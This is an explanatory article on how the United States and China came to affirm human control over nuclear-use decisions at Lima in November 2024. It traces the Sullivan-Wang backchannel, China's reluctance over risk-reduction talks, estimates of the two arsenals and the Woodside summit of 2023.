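# How the United States and China agreed in November 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear use

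## What was agreed at Lima and who negotiated it

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Peru, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." They met at Xi's hotel, on the sidelines of the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The meeting lasted 90 minutes, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step* (2024). It was their third and last meeting in person as presidents. Biden had two months left in office, and Donald Trump had won the election to succeed him eleven days earlier. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

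Neither government signed anything. The sentence appears in two separate documents, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). The Chinese text uses "stressed" where the American text uses "affirmed".

A readout is a government's own summary of a meeting. Its officials choose what to include and publish it without the other side's signature. A treaty is a single text that both governments sign and ratify, and it is legally binding. A joint statement usually has no legal force, but both governments agree on its wording and issue it under both their names. Three well-known examples are the US-China joint communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982, which cover Taiwan and the terms of the two countries' relations. Both Lima readouts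 mention them.

Both governments printed the same words about nuclear weapons, which is meaningful because readouts of the same meeting often differ. In China's readout, for example, Biden assures Xi that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence"; the White House left that line out and recorded Biden's opposition to unilateral changes by either side. When a reporter suggested to Sullivan that the two sides had obviously negotiated the nuclear sentence in advance, he did not dispute it. He replied only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside, the California town where the presidents had met a year earlier, and that there was one now. This form of commitment is still weak, because neither government agreed to let the other check anything, and a later president could drop the position without having to withdraw from a formal agreement.

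### What human control could cover

Neither government defined "human control" in its text. The phrase applies to nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures, sensors and communications that leaders use to receive warning of an attack, decide on nuclear use and pass on their orders. Software could be used at any of these stages. If a satellite detected heat that looked like missiles leaving their silos, one program might judge whether the launch was real, another might rank the president's options, and another might turn the president's choice into targets and launch orders.

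The Lima statement concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons. Read literally, it rules out a machine that launches them on its own. But a leader who has a few minutes to act and orders a launch because a program has reported an attack has also made a human decision. Neither text settles whether that would be enough human control.

China is now building the warning part of such a system. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) quotes a 2025 Pentagon assessment that satellites would detect a launch first, large ground radars would probably confirm it, and Chinese commanders could then probably fire back before the incoming warheads explode. Russia and the United States already require two independent detection methods to confirm an attack before they authorise a retaliatory launch. A country that allows itself less time to respond has stronger reasons to let machines sort and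 check the warning data.

AI already contributes to many command-and-control systems, according to Kristensen and Korda's chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They report that it is assumed to help mainly with predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and not with launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis. Outsiders can only assume this because every nuclear-armed state keeps these systems secret.

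Sullivan did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI either. He described a longer-term danger that two large nuclear powers, both strong in AI, might be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field. The principle was a first step toward agreement between them.

### Risk reduction and arms control

At the same briefing, a reporter asked Sullivan whether this was arms control. It was not as officials use the term, which refers to limits on how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. For example, New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, capped the long-range nuclear forces each side could deploy and required them to exchange data. It expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

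Sullivan described nuclear risk reduction as "the whole family of practices around trying to avoid mistake and miscalculation." These practices include hotlines and advance notice of missile tests. In September 2024, two months before Lima, China notified the United States, France and some other countries, but not its neighbours Japan and the Philippines, before it fired an intercontinental missile from Hainan Island (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*). The notice made it less likely that somebody would mistake the test for an attack, though it took no missile out of service. The Lima statement is a similar measure, and it did not require either country to give up warheads or disclose how many it had.

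Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has declared that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons, and it reaffirmed this no-first-use policy in a white paper in November 2025. The United States has never made that promise. Taken at face value, the policy leaves China's leaders only one nuclear decision, whether to retaliate. For decades they could have made it slowly, because China kept its warheads apart from its missiles. It still keeps most of them apart, but Kristensen and Korda estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that up to 34 warheads may have been with operational forces in January 2026. They also see signs that China wants to be able to launch on warning, before any explosion has confirmed the attack. With that posture, a false alarm could make China the first to use nuclear weapons while its leaders believed they were retaliating.

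### The two arsenals

The US arsenal is far larger than China's, but China's is growing. SIPRI put China at 410 warheads in January 2023 and 500 in January 2024. Kristensen and Korda's latest count is 600 for January 2025 and about 620 for January 2026. The US stockpile of usable warheads hardly changed in those years. Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces, January 2024* puts it at about 3,708 in January 2024, and it was about 3,700 in January 2026. Retired warheads awaiting dismantlement bring the US total to roughly 5,040 in both years. In three years, China's stockpile grew from about a ninth the size of the US stockpile to about a sixth.

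These are estimates, since China has never published the size of its arsenal. The Pentagon's figures are similar. Its 2023 report gave more than 500 warheads, its 2024 report more than 600, and its 2025 report the "low 600s", with a forecast of over 1,000 by 2030. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's number from the forces they observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to China's new missile silos, and their own figure of 620 depends on a similar assumption. The SIPRI yearbook also gives 620, but that adds little confidence because Kristensen and Korda worked on both estimates. Even the Pentagon's highest projection, 1,500 warheads by 2035, is less than half the current US arsenal.

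### The negotiators and the strategic channel

In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France had declared that humans would decide on nuclear use. Washington was therefore asking Beijing to match an existing US position.

Sullivan led for the American side. In *Jake Sullivan*, an interview for the podcast ChinaTalk, he told Schneider that he had considered it his responsibility to play a central role in both designing China strategy and managing the relationship. Tarun Chhabra headed the White House's new directorate for technology and national security, which Sullivan said had been created from scratch. When the two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, Chhabra led the US delegation together with Seth Center, who was then the State Department's acting envoy for new technologies.

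Sullivan's counterpart was Wang Yi, a veteran diplomat and member of the Communist Party's Politburo. Wang became China's top foreign-policy official in January 2023, as director of the office that runs the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. That summer he also returned to his old post of foreign minister, after the unexplained removal of Qin Gang. He attended the Lima meeting. Wang was senior enough to take a proposal to Xi, but he did not run the nuclear forces, which answer to the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi.

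The two men met through what the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party*, published after their first session, called a "strategic channel of communication". The fullest account is the Financial Times article *The inside story of the secret backchannel between the US and China* (Sevastopulo, 2024), which reconstructs the meetings from interviews with American and Chinese officials. *Las relaciones secretas entre EEUU y China* (Bustamante Pardo, 2024) republished the article in Spanish. Biden and Xi had agreed to set up the channel in Bali, Indonesia, in November 2022, to keep a worsening relationship from deteriorating further. The plan stalled three months later, when a Chinese spy balloon drifted across the United States. When American officials tried again, proposing a meeting in Vienna, they were not sure that Beijing would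 agree.

The sequence of events up to August 2024 follows Bustamante Pardo, and the information on whom Sullivan met in Beijing comes from The Jakarta Post's *The intense diplomacy to stop a US-China war* (2024).

| Date | Place | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Vienna | More than eight hours of talks over two days, to restart contact after the balloon |
| September 2023 | Malta | What the Woodside summit should achieve, including a dialogue on AI |
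| October 2023 | Washington | Final details for Woodside; Wang also met Biden |
| January 2024 | Bangkok | Technology controls, Taiwan, China's support for Russia |
| August 2024 | Beijing | A further round with Wang; Sullivan also met Xi and General Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission |

GZERO Media's *An Interview with outgoing US National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan* (2024) reports that Sullivan spent hundreds of hours with Wang. The teams flew in, drove to a hotel and stayed in a room there. They chose Vienna because it was about equally far from both capitals and officials could meet there without attracting much notice. Each side brought a list of strategic questions to discuss at length. The organisers limited dinner in Vienna to four officials a side so that Sullivan and Wang would talk instead of reading out prepared positions. According to one American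 official, the two sides put their talking points away and had a long and rather philosophical conversation, which the official described as rare.

Sullivan and Wang's private meetings suited hard subjects better than public diplomacy did. When Biden's senior officials first met their Chinese counterparts, in Alaska in March 2021, the two sides rebuked each other in front of the press. High-profile visits also leave little room to explore questions that neither side can readily answer. The two men's temperaments helped too. American officials found Wang forceful but, unlike his predecessor Yang Jiechi, more interested in being understood than in scoring points. Chinese officials thought Sullivan tough but preferred dealing with him.

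In Malta the pair discussed a trade in which the United States would lift sanctions on a Chinese government forensic institute and China would crack down on exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl. They also talked about reviving the military contacts that China had cut off in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

Sullivan told the Financial Times that he did not expect the channel to persuade China to change its policies. According to a Chinese official, Wang used the meetings in Vienna, Malta and Bangkok to press three points, none of them about nuclear weapons: that Taiwan was a red line, that China rejected the American description of the relationship as a competition, and that it opposed US export controls.

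## Why China avoided talks on nuclear risk before Woodside

China took part in some talks on nuclear danger in the years before Woodside. In December 2021 it joined the United States, Russia, Britain and France, the other permanent members of the UN Security Council (together called the P5), in a working paper titled *Strategic risk reduction* (2021). The five acknowledged a responsibility to work together to reduce the risk of nuclear conflict. A month later their leaders jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. China also has an agreement with Russia on advance notice of missile launches, and in 1998 it and the United States announced that they would not target nuclear weapons at each other. China's State Council Information Office cites these steps as evidence of good faith in its white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in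 the New Era* (2025).

Most of these were general declarations, and the launch agreement was with a friendly government. But China avoided regular talks with Washington about specific precautions and about its own forces. Its officials gave their reasons openly and fairly consistently. Some are good reasons to stay out of arms control but poor reasons to refuse a hotline, and by 2023 Washington was mostly asking for measures like hotlines.

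### The gap between the arsenals

In 2019 and 2020 the first Trump administration pressed China to join the United States and Russia in negotiating limits on nuclear forces. Fu Cong, then head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, repeatedly refused. In *Briefing by Mr. FU Cong*, Fu (2019) said China had "no interest" in three-way talks because its arsenal was so much smaller than the other two, and he pointed out that Britain and France took the same position. CNN (2020) reported that a year later he offered to join "the next day" if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, which he knew would not happen. SIPRI estimated that China had about 320 warheads at the time.

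This argument against limits is hard to fault. A treaty that froze the three arsenals at their existing sizes would have made China's inferiority permanent, while one that set a common ceiling would have required either enormous American and Russian cuts or permission for China to build thousands of warheads. In *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant* (2020), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript of his conversation with the Russian newspaper, Fu also called the invitation a ploy to give Washington a pretext for leaving New START. He added that the United States had damaged its credibility as a negotiator by withdrawing from other agreements.

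The argument weakened as China's arsenal grew. Fu told Kommersant that China saw no need to enlarge its forces very much, but by SIPRI's count they have since nearly doubled. Gordon (2023) reported in *China, U.S. to Meet for Rare Nuclear Arms-Control Talks* that Western experts were losing patience with the argument by late 2023. Not all of them were, and in June 2023 Jon Wolfsthal of the disarmament group Global Zero reminded an audience in Washington that the American advantage was still about ten to one.

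Tong Zhao, a scholar of Chinese nuclear policy then at Princeton, told the same audience that both fear and ambition were driving the buildup. Responsible Statecraft's *US ready for nuclear talks with Russia and China 'without preconditions'* (2023) quotes his view that China's leaders had decided they could not reason Washington out of its hostility, and that only a much stronger force would make the United States treat China more equally. If Zhao is right, Beijing had another reason to put off talks that Fu did not mention, because it expected to be in a stronger bargaining position later.

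The United States replied that nobody was asking China for cuts yet. Giving notice of a missile test is no more of a burden for a country with 400 warheads than for one with 4,000. Fu himself had told Kommersant that China was open to dialogue with the United States on several subjects, including nuclear risk reduction, as long as the talks rested on equality and mutual respect.

By August 2023 China's Foreign Ministry had replied in its *Working Paper on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023), which it submitted to a meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The ministry wrote that risk reduction measures "are no substitute for nuclear disarmament efforts" and that the countries with the largest arsenals should make deep, verifiable and legally binding cuts. A reasonable worry that Washington would offer hotlines in place of reductions is a case for demanding both, not for declining the hotline.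 Sun Xiaobo, who later held Fu's post, came close to conceding this in *Statement on Nuclear Disarmament* (2025), saying that risk reduction "can be discussed" so long as it did not become the core of the treaty's review or weaken the goal of disarmament.

### Secrecy as protection

A small nuclear force deters an enemy only if some of it would survive a first strike. An attacker who knew how many warheads China had, and where they were, could plan to destroy most of them on the ground and shoot down the rest with missile defences. Without that information, the attacker could never be confident of stopping them all. Fu told Kommersant that China therefore needed a "certain degree of ambiguity" about its numbers. He said this need was greater because the United States had some 6,000 warheads, was deploying missile defences and was talking about putting intermediate-range missiles near China.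 He also noted that China lacked the strong allies that Britain and France have.

Fu offered openness about doctrine instead of numbers. He could not see how China's doctrine could be much more transparent, since China had promised never to use nuclear weapons first. China still held this position at the treaty's 2026 review conference, where it said that there was no "one size fits all answer" on transparency and that any measures should be voluntary.

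Mallory Stewart, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, told Kimball and Giacomo (2024) in *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* that Washington regards transparency as stabilising, and that when trust is low, people do not assume the best about what they don't know. For example, Fu's interviewer told him that Marshall Billingslea, Trump's arms control envoy, had been talking about 1,000 Chinese warheads. Fu replied that the Pentagon's latest report put the number in the low 200s, and joked that he hoped Billingslea had read it. But when a government keeps its numbers secret, estimates can differ by a factor of five, and the high ones help those who want more American weapons. By October 2023, a panel appointed by Congress was warning that the United States would soon face two nuclear peers at once.

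China could have agreed to some of what Washington wanted and still kept its missile numbers secret. Notice of a test launch, for example, reveals little about how many missiles remain in their silos, and China was already giving such notice to Russia.

### No first use as the test of sincerity

Beijing's own proposal for reducing risk was a mutual pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. In January 1994 it sent the other four powers a draft treaty in which each would make that promise to the others. The August 2023 working paper lists the pledge first among its ten proposals, as either a joint statement or a treaty. The pledge suits a weaker nuclear power because it requires neither equal arsenals nor disclosure of their size. It also has merit as a safety measure, because leaders who believe the other side will not strike first have less reason to keep missiles on alert or to act on an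 uncertain warning. Fu complained that the United States was moving the other way, refusing the pledge and discussing nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks.

Washington found a no-first-use pledge difficult because of its allies. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*, a June 2023 speech, Sullivan (2023) described extended deterrence, the American promise to protect allies with nuclear weapons, as one of the country's greatest successes against proliferation, because protected allies do not need nuclear weapons of their own. A no-first-use pledge would weaken that promise for an ally facing defeat by a conventional army. Chinese officials object to extended deterrence because it keeps open the option of first use. An essay on the Chinese position for the European Leadership Network (2026) calls it a stumbling block to disarmament, partly for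 that reason.

American officials also doubted that China's promise of no first use meant much. Stewart asked how a government could have such a policy simply by declaring it while it built up its forces and prepared to launch on warning. In 2019, she said, China had called a launch-on-warning capability unnecessary and inconsistent with no first use. Sun has since argued that a mutual pledge would settle these doubts, but it is unclear how, since a treaty about intentions is no easier to verify than a declaration about them. The proposal did at least give Beijing an answer when Washington accused it of having no proposal. Sun said the Americans should respond to it immediately if they sincerely wanted to reduce nuclear risks.

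### Guardrails near China's coast

American officials use the word "guardrails" for arrangements that stop an incident from becoming a war, such as hotlines between commanders and rules for ships and aircraft that meet at close range. Chinese officials have long suspected that guardrails would mainly make the United States more comfortable operating near China. If the risk of a collision discourages some American patrols, rules that prevent collisions would remove that deterrent. The same reasoning applies to nuclear weapons, because the United States might be more willing to fight over Taiwan if it were certain the conflict would stay conventional.

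In 2021 Tan Kefei, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, said the United States should not claim to want a hotline while boosting its military presence in the region, in remarks quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2021). According to an article that year in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, a hotline could not help while the two sides lacked trust and American reconnaissance off China's coast was routine. In Singapore in June 2023, Li Shangfu, then defence minister, said China already had codes of conduct with many countries and asked why all the dangerous incidents happened near China and not near other countries, in an exchange recorded by Breaking Defense. He said the best way to prevent them was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away, and added, "Mind your own business," according to PBS. In the working paper two months later, China argued that crisis prevention should come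 before crisis management, and called it hypocritical to provoke crises while urging others to reduce nuclear risk.

The Pentagon blamed Chinese pilots for the danger. Ely Ratner, a senior defence official, counted nearly 300 coercive or risky Chinese intercepts of American, allied and partner aircraft over two years, the U.S. Air Force reported in 2023. In one, a fighter crossed 100 yards in front of an American aircraft. His figures also give reason to doubt that China's refusal to agree to guardrails deterred the Americans, because they kept flying. Kurt Campbell, Biden's senior adviser on Asia, asked Beijing for the same kind of channels it was setting up with some of its neighbours, Robert Delaney reported in the South China Morning Post. China evidently objected to what it thought the United States would do with a hotline, rather than to hotlines themselves.

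Some Chinese scholars disagreed with their government. *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, discusses two of them, Zhang Tuosheng and Liu Siwei. Both recommend more channels and more rules, which closely resembles what Washington asks for. CSIS found little in Beijing's conduct that matched their advice.

### What the Cuban missile crisis explains

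In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, traces the disagreement partly to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In his account, nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow produced nothing of substance until the crisis brought them close to war. Nine months later, they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. He argues that China's leaders never went through a similar crisis, so they lack the visceral sense of responsibility it gave both superpowers. McGuire adds that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and think the Soviet Union's concessions to Washington contributed to its decline.

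This helps to explain why Beijing felt so little urgency, and why its officials could treat a hotline as a favour to the other side. But China had a nuclear scare of its own in 1969, when border fighting with the Soviet Union led its leaders to leave Beijing for fear of an attack. Chinese officials were also aware of the Cuban crisis. In 2019, when the United States was considering new missiles in Asia, Fu said that a country that had been through that crisis would understand how China felt about missiles "at China's doorsteps". McGuire thinks the two rivals learned from the crisis to talk to each other, whereas Fu saw it as an example of what happens when one rival puts missiles next to the other. The history supports both readings, since the crisis ended with the removal of missiles and a hotline followed.

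McGuire's argument is weakest at explaining the timing of China's decisions. China cut off contacts in 2022, resumed some in 2023 and accepted the principle of human control over nuclear use in 2024, though its leaders went through nothing like the Cuban missile crisis in those years.

### Contact as something to withhold

Changes in the political relationship fit those dates much better. The habit also predates Biden's presidency. In 1999, after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade, President Jiang Zemin at first refused to take Bill Clinton's call. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, China values negotiating crisis channels as a way to build confidence and repair relations, but its leaders doubt that rapid communication itself is useful. If so, suspending talks is a natural way for China to show anger, and it loses little by doing so.

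On 5 August 2022, days after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China's Foreign Ministry announced eight countermeasures. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists three cancelled military channels: talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks, and meetings on sea and air safety under a maritime agreement. China also suspended climate talks and cooperation on illegal migrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime and narcotics. The list did not include nuclear talks because the two countries were not holding any.

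*China cancels range of US exchanges after slapping sanctions on Pelosi* (Wang, 2022) reports that the ministry called these measures justified and not excessive. There is a case for that view. Beijing considers Taiwan its most important interest, its protests had not stopped the visit, and cancelling meetings is much milder than most other ways it could have retaliated. A government that wants talks less than its rival does can also hope to get something for resuming them. But the channels became unavailable just when ships and aircraft were most likely to need them. After an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called Beijing on a special hotline and nobody answered. Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, told the Christian Science Monitor in *US-China conundrum* that China's military had never been interested in such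 channels.

Sullivan replied that nuclear danger should be handled separately from other disputes. During the Cold War, he said, the Soviet Union had engaged in "all kinds of military aggression" and still negotiated with the United States about nuclear weapons. China had shown no willingness to do the same, and it would break off nuclear talks again in July 2024.

Washington did not keep nuclear risk measures entirely separate from its disputes either. On 1 June 2023, the day before Sullivan publicly argued for doing so, the United States stopped sending Russia the day-to-day notifications that New START required, in response to Russian violations. It still gave notice of ballistic missile launches, which most directly prevents a mistaken alarm. China, by contrast, had cancelled its maritime safety meetings along with the other talks.

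### Sullivan's offer of June 2023

On 2 June 2023, Sullivan told the annual forum of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for nuclear agreements, that the United States was ready to engage China "without preconditions". He said Washington hoped the agenda would include serious discussion of strategic nuclear issues, but would still hold nuclear powers responsible for reckless behaviour and for breaking agreements.

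In this speech, Sullivan raised the idea that became the Lima statement, but he addressed it to all five powers, not only China. He proposed that they notify one another of missile launches, which he called a small, common-sense step that might build momentum toward others. The first of these was keeping a "human-in-the-loop" for the command, control and employment of nuclear weapons. He also listed crisis communication channels, openness about nuclear policy, doctrine and budgets, and rules for non-nuclear weapons that could affect nuclear deterrence. The Deccan Herald described the plan as an attempt at a global accord under which AI could never authorise nuclear use without a human in the decision loop. It also reported that Chinese officials had so far refused even to discuss limits on their nuclear work.

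From Beijing's perspective, Sullivan's offer of talks without preconditions left most of its objections unanswered. He did not mention no first use. Beijing was willing to discuss doctrine, at least among the five powers, but Sullivan also complained that it would not disclose the size of its nuclear forces. Fu had said that China needed to keep its numbers ambiguous. In the same speech, Sullivan promised to replace every leg of the American nuclear force and invest in conventional hypersonic missiles, so that the United States could negotiate from a "position of strength". He also said that the United States did not need to outnumber Russia and China combined, which might have reassured China.

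Sullivan said little about the broken-off military contacts. He said the United States was "ready to talk when you're ready to talk", according to Breaking Defense's *White House pushes P-5 agreement on missile launch notification* (2023). China had just declined a meeting between Austin and Li Shangfu because Li was under American sanctions, and Sullivan did not directly address that. Two days later, Li told the Americans to mind their own business.

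The working paper of 8 August is the nearest thing to a reply to Sullivan, though it was not addressed to him. In it, the ministry said that no risk reduction measures could apply universally because the nuclear powers' forces and policies differed so much. It called on those powers to lower the alert status of their weapons and to avoid accidental or unauthorised launches. Without naming AI, it also asked for a comprehensive assessment of "emerging technologies" and for discussions under the United Nations that could lead to international rules. This left Beijing uncommitted on whether a human must make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

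### The consultation of 6 November 2023

China agreed to talk in the autumn, as both governments prepared for a summit. Zhao told Gordon that the meeting was part of a broader push to improve the atmosphere before Biden and Xi met, and that his expectations were modest. Beijing's decision to withhold contact a year earlier had also depended largely on the state of relations with Washington.

Stewart led the American side and Sun Xiaobo the Chinese side in talks at the State Department in Washington. US officials called the talks the first of their kind since the Obama administration. *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023) points to a 2018 meeting in Beijing where, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, officials exchanged views on nuclear policy. Either way, the two governments had gone about five years or more without such talks.

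The Americans wanted to ask about China's doctrine and the purpose of its buildup. According to *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024), they also proposed missile launch notifications, a crisis hotline, and measures to keep the two countries' activities in space from interfering with each other.

The two governments' public accounts of the talks barely overlap. In *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023), China's Foreign Ministry called the exchange "in-depth, candid and constructive". It listed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, cooperation among the five powers, nuclear security, export controls, the biological and chemical weapons conventions, outer space and conventional arms control. It mentioned neither China's own arsenal nor the American proposals, and stressed that dialogue must rest on mutual respect.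 The State Department also called the talks candid, but said it had emphasised greater Chinese transparency and practical measures to reduce strategic risks, "including nuclear and outer space".

A senior American official was franker the next day, saying in Reuters' *US says China reveals little in arms control talks* that holding the meeting was constructive in itself but that he or she would not call it substantive, because that word "implies more of a back-and-forth than occurred." The Americans had learned nothing new about China's forces or doctrine. Stewart was more generous in her interview with Kimball and Giacomo five months later. She said the Chinese had asked questions, which she had encouraged, but had made no proposals and could not answer many of hers. She had brought officials from several agencies and wanted China to send more people with the right expertise. The problems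 she described may have stemmed as much from the Chinese system as from Beijing's reluctance, since Sun, like Wang Yi, was a diplomat with no authority over the nuclear forces.

Neither government's statement mentions AI, and none of the three American proposals concerned it. Stewart discussed military AI at some length in the same interview without connecting it to the November meeting. AI may have come up at the meeting, but there is no published account of it. Sullivan and Wang had already discussed a dialogue on AI in Malta that September, which suggests that the White House was handling the subject through the strategic channel. Even so, Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* observes that the two countries do not seem to have had many direct conversations about military AI by then.

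The senior official would not treat one meeting as a sign that China was ready to separate nuclear risk from its other disputes with Washington. Reuters reported that further talks might depend on the presidents. Nine days before Woodside, China had met the Americans once and had made no commitments, including on a date for a second meeting.

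## The Woodside summit of November 2023: a pledge expected and not reached

On 11 November 2023, five days after the arms control talks in Washington, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, published *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* by Patrick, Magnier and Wang. They wrote that the two leaders were "poised to pledge a ban" on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones, and in "the control and deployment of nuclear warheads". They expected the announcement the following Wednesday, when the presidents were due to meet near San Francisco.

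The reporters relied on two unnamed "sources familiar with the matter", who are about as likely to have been American as Chinese. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* describes the Post as a venerable independent paper that has become increasingly supportive of Beijing, which might suggest a Chinese source, but two of the reporters were in San Francisco and the third was in Washington.

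### What officials and analysts expected

The White House had been lowering expectations before the story appeared. On 9 November, in its *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2023), officials told reporters not to expect "a long list of outcomes or deliverables". Asked whether fentanyl, AI and American detainees would come up, one of them said all three might. They mentioned arms control only as a subject on which lower-level officials had begun to consult.

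Two days after the story, a reporter asked Sullivan whether the presidents would agree to ban AI in autonomous weapons. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), he replied that AI would of course be part of the discussion, but that he could not confirm the report and was "not exactly sure where it came from." Neither the question nor his answer mentioned nuclear weapons. Matt Murray, the State Department's senior official for APEC, said before the summit that he did not expect an agreement on AI.

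By 14 November, some journalists had more accurate expectations. Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023) cited people who expected a formal channel for discussing AI, possibly a working group. Bishop (2023), in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, had heard the same and wrote, "I would be shocked if they go so far as a pledge". He also thought Beijing wanted a working group so that it could complain about American technology controls.

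The drone part of the Post's story was never very plausible. Washington had spent 2023 promoting a non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI, partly to fend off calls for a treaty against "killer robots". China says it supports a ban, but it counts a weapon as autonomous only if no human oversees it and nobody can shut it off. According to Breaking Defense, that definition excludes the vast majority of systems any military might want to build. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution told Semafor that both countries had used autonomous drones for some time, and he doubted they would give them up just because AI was now controlling them. A US president also arguably cannot commit to a binding ban without Congress.

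The nuclear part was more believable. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Breaking Defense before the summit that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI's role in nuclear command and control. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, called this the "lowest-hanging fruit", because "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree that AI should not control nuclear weapons. MacCarthy thought an agreement on nuclear systems was more likely than one on drones.

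Others were less hopeful. Oriana Skylar Mastro of Stanford University told the Post that keeping AI out of nuclear command and control should be one of the two countries' first agreements. But she doubted that Biden and Xi would agree even to talks on it, according to Asia Times. Tong Zhao, by then at the Carnegie Endowment, thought the two sides "may not be there yet" on a formal agreement about AI.

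The Post's sources may have mistaken an American goal for a settled agreement. According to Lawfare, news reports before the summit indicated that Washington wanted a commitment to keep autonomy out of nuclear command and control or, failing that, a formal dialogue about it. The summit produced neither a commitment nor a formal dialogue.

### What the presidents agreed

Biden and Xi met for about four hours on 15 November at Filoli, a country estate in Woodside. At a press conference afterwards, Biden announced three results and did not mention nuclear weapons (White House, *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference*, 2023). China would act against the export of chemicals used to make fentanyl, the two militaries would resume direct contact, and the governments would "get our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues" in AI.

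The two governments described the AI result differently. According to the White House readout, the government talks were meant to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), also announces "China-U.S. government talks on AI" in a list of areas for "dialogue and cooperation", but does not mention the risks or safety of AI. Elsewhere, it describes AI as a common interest, like trade and climate change, and includes Xi's complaint that American export controls are stifling China's technological progress. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), a two-sentence item from the state news agency, does not give the purpose of the talks either.

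Both governments had agreed to talk about AI without publicly agreeing on an agenda. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, said the two teams would work on AI "particularly in the national security realm" (Grabien, *Kirby Says Biden Stands by Calling Xi Jinping a Dictator*), but nothing in the Chinese text committed Beijing to that. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called the result modest and the Chinese wording vaguer than the American (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, 2023). The presidents seem to have spent little time on the subject. Sarah Beran, the National Security Council's senior director for China, said Biden "just very briefly touched on AI as a transformative technology" (Breaking Defense, *Still ways to go before mil-to-mil talks with China restart*, 2023).

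The military result was more specific, and the two texts list almost the same items. The governments would resume high-level contacts, defence policy talks, meetings on maritime safety, and telephone calls between theatre commanders. The last three were the channels China had cancelled after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The Chinese readout adds that they would resume "on the basis of equality and respect".

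Isaac Kardon, who wrote the military part of the Carnegie commentary, thought Beijing was restoring these contacts in exchange for something else, as it usually did. He called it "a heroic assumption" that China's military would pick up the phone in a crisis. The contacts were also slow to restart. China had no defence minister at the time, so Lloyd Austin had no counterpart to call. He did not meet the new minister, Dong Jun, in person until May 2024.

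### No sentence on nuclear control

Neither readout addresses who or what decides to use nuclear weapons. The American text refers to nuclear weapons only in a call for the "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula". It also lists arms control and nonproliferation among the topics of working-level consultations that would continue, along with Asia-Pacific affairs and maritime issues. The Chinese text mentions neither nuclear weapons nor arms control.

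The format of the summit's readouts probably did not prevent a nuclear pledge. Several passages in the two readouts are nearly identical, including a long one on climate change and another on preventing conflict and keeping lines of communication open. Officials had evidently agreed on that wording in advance. If they had also agreed on a nuclear sentence, they could have published it the same way, without signing anything, as they did with the Lima statement a year later.

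At a briefing after the summit, a senior American official came closest to explaining why there was no pledge. *China's Xi says he has no plans of China military action* (2023), from the market news site investingLive, reports the official as saying that the two sides were not yet ready for a declaration or framework on AI, which would require more serious interactions. The official also said that using AI in military or nuclear operations creates real risks, and that the two sides had discussed the need for China to be more open about its nuclear forces. Of the nuclear topics, openness was the one Beijing found hardest to accept.

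### Where the nuclear question went

The New York Times, quoted in Lawfare, reported that the governments had set up no formal discussions on barring AI from nuclear command and control. Biden's aides said instead that Sullivan "would keep talking with Wang Yi" about it, so the two men had presumably discussed it before Woodside, though neither government had said so.

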